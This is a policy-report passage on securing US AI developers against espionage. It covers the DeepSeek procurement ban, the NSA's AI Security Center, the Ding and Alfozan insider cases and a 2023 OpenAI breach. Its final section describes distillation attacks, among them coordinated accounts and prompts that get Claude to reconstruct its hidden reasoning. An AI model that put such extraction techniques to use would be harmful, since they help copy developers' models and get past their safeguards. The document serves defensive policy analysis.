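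The order against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is more informative. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, told civilian agencies to stop buying its products and remove those they had. He wrote that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government can demand it, according to Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Mullin also encouraged agencies to watch the traffic leaving their networks until they had removed the software, which is advice a private company could use immediately. But the order was released on July 24, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), and the public notice appeared on October 20. (Johnson dates Mullin's letter to June 26, which would make the delay longer.)

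### Advice without obligation

Mullin's order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It is meant to protect government data from a Chinese AI company, whereas American developers need protection from the suppliers they use to build their models.

Exclusion orders affect developers that sell to the government. A contractor must make a reasonable search for banned products in its work under an affected contract. If it finds any, it must tell the contracting officer within three business days and report on its response within another ten, according to Crowell & Moring. The DeepSeek order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, so a startup that adapts one of its free models could lose civilian agencies as customers. These rules do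 not require a developer to check the servers on which it trains a commercial model.

The published guides are voluntary for private companies, and they are weakest on hardware. The eight-country guide recommends writing security duties into contracts and asking suppliers for an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into a model. On chips and servers, NCSC-NZ mostly recommends the same precautions as for other computer equipment. The guide has no case study on hardware and does not discuss chipmaking machines. The NSA is the only American agency that joined it, though CISA and the FBI had helped write the data guide a year earlier.

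### Whether to go further

The Commerce Department can already restrict private purchases of technology from foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used this power to bar the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its security software to anyone in the United States. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* recommended keeping such technology out of the infrastructure that supports advanced AI. Commerce could use the same power to ban particular foreign equipment from AI data centers without waiting for the council, whose orders cover only government systems.

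The case for having intelligence agencies look for these weak points is that they might know who wrote the software inside a cloud company's servers. A developer can question the company but has little chance of finding that out itself. A developer racing its rivals may also spend less on checking suppliers than would be best for the country, since it would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. There is little sign that the voluntary approach is keeping up. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) from CSC 2.0, the successor to a cyber commission that Congress set up, found that the country's ability to protect itself from cyber threats was stalling.

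Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, warned in October against overregulating AI, Starks reported. There are also practical reasons for caution. A ban works on a company like Kaspersky because customers can buy from someone else, which is not true of TSMC or ASML. XZ Utils was free software, so there was no seller to ban. The NSA guide says it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering training data, so a detailed legal standard could soon be out of date. If the evidence is secret, a company that loses its American customers may not learn enough about the accusation to answer it.

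Commerce could avoid most of these difficulties by banning equipment only when it has specific evidence and customers have an alternative, and by leaving training data to voluntary guidance. Congress, however, is looking mainly at government purchasing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Representative William Timmons, would change the council's powers under the part of federal law that covers public contracts.

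Without any new rule, ODNI could help developers by giving their cleared security staff the critical-nodes list, writing it first if it does not exist. A developer that learned that two of its cloud companies depended on the same vulnerable part could spread its work differently, without knowing how the agencies had found out.

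## The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA's AI Security Center dates from 2023. Trump's June 2026 memorandum told the NSA to build its partnerships with AI companies through the center, so any government warning to AI developers about weaknesses in their suppliers may well come from there. The public knows far more about how the NSA helps defense contractors than about what it does for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

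### Why a spy agency protects companies

Besides intercepting foreign communications, the NSA defends the government's classified systems, the military's networks and the "defense industrial base", the more than 100,000 companies that supply the military. Each job helps with the other. Intercepted messages can alert the defenders to an attack, and NSA staff who break into foreign networks know what to look for when defending American ones.

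General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023. He said it would help industry understand the threats to its intellectual property (The Washington Times, 2023). An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted in *NSA AI Security Center* (Schneier, 2023).

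Nakasone put the AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The NSA had opened the Collaboration Center in 2020 to work with private companies, so the AI specialists joined colleagues who already dealt with industry.

It is less clear whom the AI center serves. Its NSA web page gives its goal as defending "the Nation's AI". In August 2026, the Collaboration Center's page mentioned only advice for national security systems and the defense industrial base. A developer with no government business belongs to neither group. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The office has since become the Super Intelligence Security Center.

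### What a defense contractor gets

Any company with an active military contract or subcontract, or with access to nonpublic military information, can use the Collaboration Center's services. The company emails the NSA to confirm that it qualifies, then signs a short agreement. Commercial providers help set up the services, sometimes in less than 30 minutes, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. The Defense Department pays for the services. Nondisclosure agreements cover the partnerships, according to NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024).

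| Service | How it works | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Protective DNS | Checks every web address that the company's computers look up and blocks known malicious ones | 4 billion blocks by November 2024 |
| Attack surface management | Lists and scans equipment that outsiders can reach over the internet | More than 550 warnings in 2023, with replies to 80% |
| Threat intelligence collaboration | Gives the company nonpublic reports and a channel for questions | Hundreds of reports by November 2024 |
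| Autonomous penetration testing | Software imitates a hacker, then checks the company's repairs | More than 50,000 flaws at about 200 firms by August 2025 |

The intelligence channel is unclassified, and staff can open it in a phone app (NSA, 2023). The security chief in the Singapore case could share such a report with colleagues without clearance, though the NSA would still have to approve its release.

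The testing program has probably produced the clearest benefit. Companies fixed more than 70% of the flaws it found, according to Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025). One test took five minutes to reach an internal file system holding over 3 million sensitive documents on nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reported that the head of Horizon3.ai, which supplies the software, expected the program to grow to 1,000 firms in 2025. A leading AI developer employs people to run such tests, but the program might help a thirty-person developer find a forgotten server full of training code.

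The service's 4 billion blocks do not represent 4 billion attacks, because an infected laptop may try the same bad address thousands of times. The NSA's own intelligence accounted for more than 140 million of the blocks, or about 3.5%, and commercial lists of malicious sites presumably accounted for most of the rest. The NSA's share was much higher for a group of more than 20 companies supplying American forces in Europe. Its information accounted for 3.2 million of the 3.4 million threats blocked for that group, according to NSA (2024). One large campaign could explain the difference, or the NSA's secret intelligence may matter most to companies that foreign governments single out, as they do AI developers.

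The Collaboration Center had one industry partner when it started and more than 1,300 four years later. By then, about 1,000 companies, at most 1% of the defense industrial base, had enrolled in the contractor services. In fiscal 2024 the NSA also began offering analytic support to semiconductor manufacturers, whose chips AI developers need.

### What the NSA gets back

Companies that use the web filter give the NSA records of the addresses their computers look up, which came to 70 million lookups a day in May 2024, according to NSA (2024). A single firm might dismiss an odd address as a mistake, but an analyst who sees it at nine firms that all make submarine parts can recognize a campaign, and intercepted messages may show who is running it. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's head of cybersecurity, described contractors' information being "married" with signals intelligence, according to Defense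 Daily's *NSA Collaboration With DIB Paying Dividends For Cybersecurity In Other Sectors*.

In late 2022, a company noticed Chinese hackers attacking important defense contractors through a previously unknown flaw in Citrix networking equipment. The NSA immediately gave other contractors the technical signs of the attack so they could search their own networks, and it worked with industry every day for two months. It published a warning when Citrix released a fix. Within days, the number of vulnerable servers in the United States and allied countries had fallen by almost 25%, though about three quarters were still exposed.

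The NSA sometimes discovers a threat before the targeted companies do. While helping more than 50 companies that carry military cargo, its analysts found that several had software with known flaws and that hackers were trying to exploit them. The NSA alerted the companies, which installed the fixes within hours and confirmed that no one had broken in. This warning does about as well on the five questions as a warning can, although the NSA named no companies and outsiders have only its account of what happened.

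In the case most relevant to an AI developer's staff, a cybersecurity company told the NSA about a campaign to trick contractors' employees, and the NSA passed on details that helped the targeted companies spot it. The NSA could help AI developers spot fake recruiters in the same way. For example, three developers might each have one message from the man in Singapore, and the NSA might know who pays him. An analyst with all of this information could tell a fourth developer which consulting firm to watch for.

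### The leading AI companies

Kristina Walter took over the Collaboration Center in June 2024. At a conference that September, she said her team was forming a small number of partnerships with important AI companies. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the NSA would share what it knew about foreign governments targeting or misusing AI so that the companies could disrupt the activity. Walter would not name the companies, but said the NSA chose them for their likely effect on national security. General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, said at the same conference that protecting intellectual property was one way the AI center could provide value, according to the U.S. Air Force.

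Walter also expected to publish advisories jointly with AI companies, as the NSA does with other agencies. The AI center's two main guides have only government co-authors.

Little about the partnerships became public in 2025. In August, an NSA official said the defense industrial base now included companies from new industries, which can include AI providers. The Pentagon had recently given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so all four could have signed up for the contractor services. None appears to have announced doing so.

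In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said there were "a lot of conversations" with the companies that build the most advanced models. DiMolfetta reported that Kosiba was mostly talking about getting access to those models, which is separate from protecting them from spies.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on December 6, gives the fullest account of contact with the companies. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a Commerce Department testing center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The models had not broken it, but the companies thought they might with enough computing power. The private discussions began in the summer. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to read other countries'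 secrets.

The Trump administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then urged organizations to move to newer encryption sooner than the companies had expected. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these weaknesses posed no immediate danger.

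This episode shows that leading developers will tell the NSA about something very sensitive and that both sides can keep it secret for months, but the information went mostly from the companies to the government. VandeHei described a general fear of Chinese theft but no warning to a developer about a particular hacker or employee. The AI Security Center's part in the discussions is not public.

### Advice on guarding models and data

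The AI center published its first guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, on April 15, 2024, with CISA, the FBI and cyber agencies from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The guide is mainly for military contractors and operators of classified systems that use AI built by someone else, but it is also relevant to developers that run their own models. The agencies recommended keeping model weights in an isolated part of the network or in tamper-resistant hardware. They also suggested disabling unneeded communication features on the machines, so that a thief has fewer ways to copy the weights out.

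*AI Data Security* followed on May 22, 2025. Besides the advice on poisoned training data discussed earlier, it covers theft. It advises companies to sort data by sensitivity, restrict access to it, encrypt it and erase old drives properly. These steps also protect part of the training method, since the files show how the developer selected and cleaned its material. The agencies also recommended digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers. The encryption weaknesses announced in December 2026 make that advice more pressing, since the newer standards do not share them.

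Both guides are sound but rather basic for a company with a large security team. Later publications moved further from espionage. A December 2025 guide that the NSA joined in publishing covers AI in industrial equipment, and one from October 2026 covers AI agents that take harmful actions their users did not intend, according to NSA (2026). The September 2026 advisory on distillation was much closer to what developers need, though.

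### Why a developer might keep its distance

The best reason to work with the NSA is that it can lawfully read foreign spies' messages, which a company can't do. VandeHei also judged it the only federal agency with the people and skills to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. But the agency doesn't investigate crimes inside the United States, so the FBI would still have to interview the engineer in the Singapore case.

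Membership is voluntary, which limits what the NSA can see. Contractors have no duty to report incidents to the Collaboration Center, though their military contracts may require them to report elsewhere. A developer could therefore receive all of the NSA's warnings without telling it about break-ins at the company.

Some companies also have reason to be wary of the NSA because it is a spy agency. In 2013, documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had tapped links between Google's data centers abroad. A company that reports a flaw in widely used software has to trust the NSA to get it fixed rather than exploit it for spying. Walter insisted that the Collaboration Center's work with companies played no part in American hacking operations. She also dismissed the worry that partners would attract more attacks, saying that foreign governments were already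 targeting them.

The newer difficulty is that the NSA also judges the companies' products. Under Trump's June 2026 executive order on early access to models, it uses a secret test of hacking ability to decide which ones qualify. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that a company can refuse the access but "can't decline the label". VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which goes well beyond the order's voluntary arrangement. A security chief might reasonably hesitate to show the NSA an unfinished defense if the same agency could delay the company's next release.

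The NSA has its own reasons to protect the models from theft. It has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cited. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would have the same tool. The NSA could make it easier for companies to cooperate by promising that the staff who receive a company's security reports won't pass them to the staff who test its models.

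### What Congress has proposed

Nakasone created the AI center on his own authority, and lawmakers have since tried to establish it in law. In May 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have done this and had the center provide a place for outside researchers to test the security of AI models. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill of June 2025, would address espionage more directly by having the center write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries. The House Intelligence Committee's 2026 bill would also establish the center in law.

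The details of any legislation would matter more than the AI Security Center's legal status. The Collaboration Center exchanges information with companies under a provision of the 2019 defense act and a 2020 delegation of authority for the defense industrial base. A developer with no military business may not fit that arrangement well, so Congress could state explicitly that the NSA may help such developers on the same terms as contractors. It could also require the AI Security Center to report each year, in secret if necessary, how many AI developers it has warned and how long each warning took.

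## Insiders and intruders at Google and OpenAI

Most of the NSA's services for contractors defend against attacks over the internet. They would have done little to stop a Google engineer who copied files at work, or the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a meeting room. Those two cases and a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI are among the best-documented security incidents at leading AI developers. In all three cases, as far as is publicly known, the company involved found out before the government did.

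### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Linwei (Leon) Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Prosecutors wrote in the March 2024 indictment that he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Security software that scans outgoing traffic for known company documents can miss a retyped or pasted copy, and Google did not notice the uploads at the time.

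The material described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its AI. It covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), its systems built on graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a custom network card that moves data between them. The seven categories of trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. For a country with many engineers but limited access to the best chips, these designs might be worth more than the weights of a single model, which newer models soon surpass.

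Around June 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which offered him about $14,800 a month, according to the indictment. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. While still employed by Google, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

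### How Google noticed, and when the FBI came in

Google's first known alert came on December 2, 2023, about 19 months after Ding began copying files. According to the indictment, the company detected him uploading more files to a second personal account while he was in China. A Google investigator questioned him on December 8. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted any company information in his possession.

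Google seems to have accepted Ding's signed promise for about three weeks. During that time, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7. The Justice Department said he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. That places the download after his promise.

Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. The indictment does not explain how Google found out. The company cut off his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past activity, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the door of a Google building, making it appear that he was at work in the United States while he was in China.

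FBI agents searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight, and obtained the contents of the cloud account a week later. Prosecutors have not published the date Google called the FBI, but the government acted within eight days of Google understanding what it had found. If Google had searched his history on December 8 instead of taking his word, the FBI could have had nearly a month to act before his flight.

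The FBI arrested Ding in Newark, California, that March. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the case at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

### What the jury decided about China

The original indictment charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft, as the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* shows. In February 2025 a grand jury replaced it with an indictment on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

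Under federal law, theft is economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, its agent or an organization it controls. The prosecutors' best evidence was Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai in late 2023, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government with an AI supercomputer and research on custom chips.

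The verdict established what Ding intended or knew, but not what China gained. The Justice Department's summary of the evidence does not mention any Chinese official giving Ding orders or receiving files from him. The FBI's Roman Rozhavsky nevertheless said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", which suggests a spy working under instructions. The published evidence fits an ambitious founder hoping for state support at least as well. The difference matters for preventing future thefts, because the NSA cannot detect a thief by intercepting his orders if he acts on his own.

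Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, since thousands of Google employees could open them. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The jury rejected the argument, but it should still worry other AI developers, because a company that lets most of its engineers read most of its designs makes them easier to steal and lets the thief argue that they were never secret.

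Each economic espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and each theft count up to 10 years and $250,000, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*. Actual sentences are usually far below these maximums. When IANS covered the case again on December 2, 2026, it reported the conviction but no sentence. Ding can appeal after the judge sentences him and enters judgment.

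### The intrusion OpenAI kept to itself

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Cade Metz of The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either because, according to the Times, they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and so did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

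One weakness in that reasoning is that a company can see what an intruder did in its network but often can't see whom the intruder works for or sells to. Chinese intelligence agencies buy stolen data from private hackers. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company that sometimes broke into email accounts on its own initiative and then tried to sell the contents to the government. Its usual price was between $10,000 and $75,000 per inbox. The executives may well have guessed right about the hacker, but they gave the government no chance to check. An FBI agent might have recognized the tools used against OpenAI from another case, or might have learned nothing.

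They were probably within their rights, since no general rule required a private AI company to report this kind of theft to the FBI. But a rival would want to read conversations from an engineers' forum, where people explain what worked and what failed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the intrusion, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he has said the memo was part of the reason. The company denied that and disputed his description of its security. It has since brought in the former FBI and NSA officials described earlier, though nobody has shown that it did so because of the intrusion.

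### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room during a routine sweep of a San Francisco office, and the company called the FBI. Someone had wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about September 28, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

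The meetings in that room often covered unreleased research, product plans and dealings with the government. A recorder could capture all of that without anyone accessing the company's network.

OpenAI suspected Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined in July 2025. The room had no camera, but other cameras in the building had filmed him near it nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter. The company used its own AI models to study the device and trace its origin, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). It then put a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Staff opened an unattended bag and found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

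Prosecutors allege that Alfozan spent more than a month planning this with ChatGPT and an internal AI tool (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). He allegedly asked about the company's addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. Many employees ask where meeting rooms are, so those questions would have been hard to recognize as a warning.

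On October 9, OpenAI fired Alfozan and the FBI arrested him. He had a one-way ticket to fly to Saudi Arabia with his wife and child on October 12. His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, said the flight was prepaid and the allegations were out of character. OpenAI reported no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

### What Alfozan is charged with

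Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. The offense includes "endeavoring" to use a recording device, so the government does not have to prove that he captured any conversation. It also does not have to prove a foreign connection, and prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

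Officials have still talked about the case as a matter of national security. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton promised to protect American intellectual property from foreign threats, and FBI Director Kash Patel called that work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

Evidence of a Saudi connection came out in the argument over bail. Prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with Alfozan on WhatsApp in 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May, and Alfozan allegedly answered "100", meaning he agreed. The Saudi consulate offered to help fund his bail, according to a WIRED story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held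 Pending Trial* (2026). Alfozan was also a partner in RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm.

A job offer is legal, and a consulate is allowed to help a citizen in jail. Even prosecutors left the Saudi engineer's motive open, suggesting in a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

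Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on October 19 because he might flee. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to put up $500,000, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). His new lawyer, David Rizk, had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete, according to CNBC reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They are still examining hundreds of audio files from his computer, IANS reported. The files might be recordings from OpenAI or have nothing to do with the company.

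The Justice Department asked the court on November 25 to put him back in custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported on December 3 that he was due in court that afternoon for a hearing on the request.

### Who knew first

| Question | Ding at Google | 2023 intrusion at OpenAI | Alfozan at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first? | Google | OpenAI, as far as is known | OpenAI |
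| Whom did they tell? | FBI | Staff and board | FBI |
| How soon? | FBI search 8 days after Google learned of the Beijing pitch, about 19 months after the copying began | Staff told by April 2023; never reported to the FBI, according to the Times | FBI arrest 9 days after the discovery |
| How specific was the information? | A name, accounts and files | Not public | A name, a device and video |
| What changed? | FBI seized his devices; a jury convicted him | No known government action | OpenAI fired him; prosecution continues |

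No official has publicly claimed that an agency warned the company in any of these cases. There may have been a secret tip, since prosecutors would have good reason to leave it out of a public complaint. But Google's account of the uploads and OpenAI's account of a routine sweep explain the discoveries well enough without a tip.

The government helped afterward, when agents could search a home, seize computers and stop someone from boarding a plane, which no company's security department can do. Both engineers had one-way tickets, and the FBI reached Ding's home the day before his flight. If a company spends several weeks on an internal inquiry before calling the FBI, its suspect may leave the country first.

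It is harder to say what the agencies could have known earlier. Ding's talks with a Chinese company and his pitch in Beijing left traces abroad, as did Alfozan's messages with the Saudi royal. American intelligence may have collected some or none of these. If the NSA had seen Alfozan's messages, its analysts would normally have masked his name, because privacy rules treat permanent residents like citizens. They would also have seen a recruitment offer, but the published extracts don't mention a recorder.

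A case from the aircraft industry shows what can happen when the government does learn of spying first. In 2017, Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used a false name to cultivate an engineer at GE Aviation who had given a talk at a university in Nanjing. The FBI found out and approached GE. With help from the company and the engineer, agents lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. A judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The case resembles the Singapore dinner, with the FBI using the engineer's cooperation against the spy. The operation depended on a foreign officer making contact, and neither Ding nor Alfozan is known to have needed such contact.

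### The China Initiative

Looking for insiders burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Ding was born in China and Alfozan in Saudi Arabia, and many of their former colleagues also come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% had earned theirs in the United States.

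Pernik asked the public not to draw conclusions from the national origin of his client, Alfozan, which he said seemed to be the focus of attention. He pointed to the many years Alfozan had spent living, studying and raising a family in the United States. The Justice Department had begun its headline with "Saudi National", though the law on secret recording applies equally to everyone.

Chinese-born researchers have more reason than most to worry. In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions started the China Initiative, a Justice Department program meant to counter economic espionage and other Chinese threats. Reporters at MIT Technology Review examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the main law against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", usually a professor's failure to disclose Chinese ties on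 a form. Of the 148 defendants, 130 were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted, partly because many of the others were abroad and out of reach.

Some of the cases against the professors failed. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 with hiding Chinese affiliations from the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said he had not needed to disclose them. At the trial of Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on a no-fly list. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted Hu in September 2021.

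The damage went beyond the defendants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, and 61% had considered leaving. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, if scientists move to China because of the program, they take their knowledge with them, which transfers it more reliably than most spies could.

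Matthew Olsen, who led the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022. He said that grouping the cases under that name had contributed to a harmful perception of bias. In September 2024, the House voted to revive a version of the program, but the bill did not become law.

### The reply from prosecutors

Olsen's review concluded that genuine concerns about national security, rather than bias, had motivated his prosecutors. He kept pursuing Chinese espionage under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Justice Department has said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions involve conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney whose office charged Chen, argued in 2020 that if France were running a campaign like China's, his office would be looking for French suspects. By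 the end of 2021 he too thought the program had lost its focus.

Security officials add that foreign-born staff are often victims of foreign intelligence services, which can threaten their relatives in their home countries. By this argument, ignoring employees' origins would leave the most exposed of them without help.

Both points have some force, but neither justifies suspecting a whole group. The 80% figure covers the cases that prosecutors chose to bring, so it partly reflects where agents looked. Even if it measured the threat perfectly, it would be very weak evidence about any particular Chinese-born engineer, because almost no such engineers steal anything. If an employee has relatives in Shanghai, that is a good reason to explain how to report a threat, but not to take away the employee's access to the code.

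Tse had grounds to ask about Alfozan's relationship with the Saudi government, because the government's offer to pay his bail affected the chance that he would return to court. The question concerned a specific tie rather than his nationality, and a judge could ask the same of an American-born defendant backed by a foreign government.

Too much caution about prejudice can also do harm. Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2024 that OpenAI's HR department had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, the company confused a warning about a government with an accusation against its staff. Employees who expect that reaction will keep quiet about a real problem.

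The discoveries at Google and OpenAI suggest that companies can limit the unfairness by using checks that don't depend on nationality. An unusual upload alerted Google, and a sweep of meeting rooms alerted OpenAI. Companies could also check text pasted out of sensitive files, compare badge records with the location of laptops, and ask every employee to declare outside jobs. Google could have caught Ding through several of these checks before December 2023. The personnel vetting that Trump's 2026 memorandum offers would probably not have caught either man, since each used his real name and had a solid record at well-known American companies.

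## The 2026 warnings about copying models through their answers

A company can copy some of what Claude or ChatGPT can do without the building access that Ding and Alfozan had. It can distill the model by buying its answers and training its own model on them. American developers complained about Chinese distillation in February 2026, the White House took up the complaint in April, and three agencies published an advisory about it in September.

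### How distillation works

Engineers call the model being trained the "student" and the model that supplies the answers the "teacher". The student's developer writes many questions in an area where the student is weak, such as fixing faulty code, sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers. Training then gradually adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough examples, the student also gets better at similar questions that the developer never sent to the teacher.

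Copying can involve only a few thousand answers. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

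A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. The student attempts a problem several times, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

The most useful answers for training a student model include the reasoning steps. The steps in a math solution, for example, can teach it a method it can use on other problems, rather than just one result. Developers therefore often hide a model's full reasoning, and distillers try to recover it. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

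People who copy a model this way send their requests through the same service that ordinary customers pay for, so they don't need to break into the developer's systems. Each request can look harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

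Distillation also yields less than stealing the weights. Stolen weights give a thief the whole model, including abilities nobody has tested, while a distiller gets only what its questions draw out. The distiller still needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it. The trained model may do well on tests that resemble the training questions but poorly on unfamiliar work. A developer can also cut off a distiller partway through, but can't get stolen weights back.

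### What the developers reported

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model and shook stock markets, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by the Chinese company. Detailed complaints followed a year later.

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other leading developers. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its defenses, and thought Chinese university laboratories were using its models in similar ways. In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI wrote that the attempts were continuing through "new, obfuscated methods".

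Google also complained at about the same time. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini model. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

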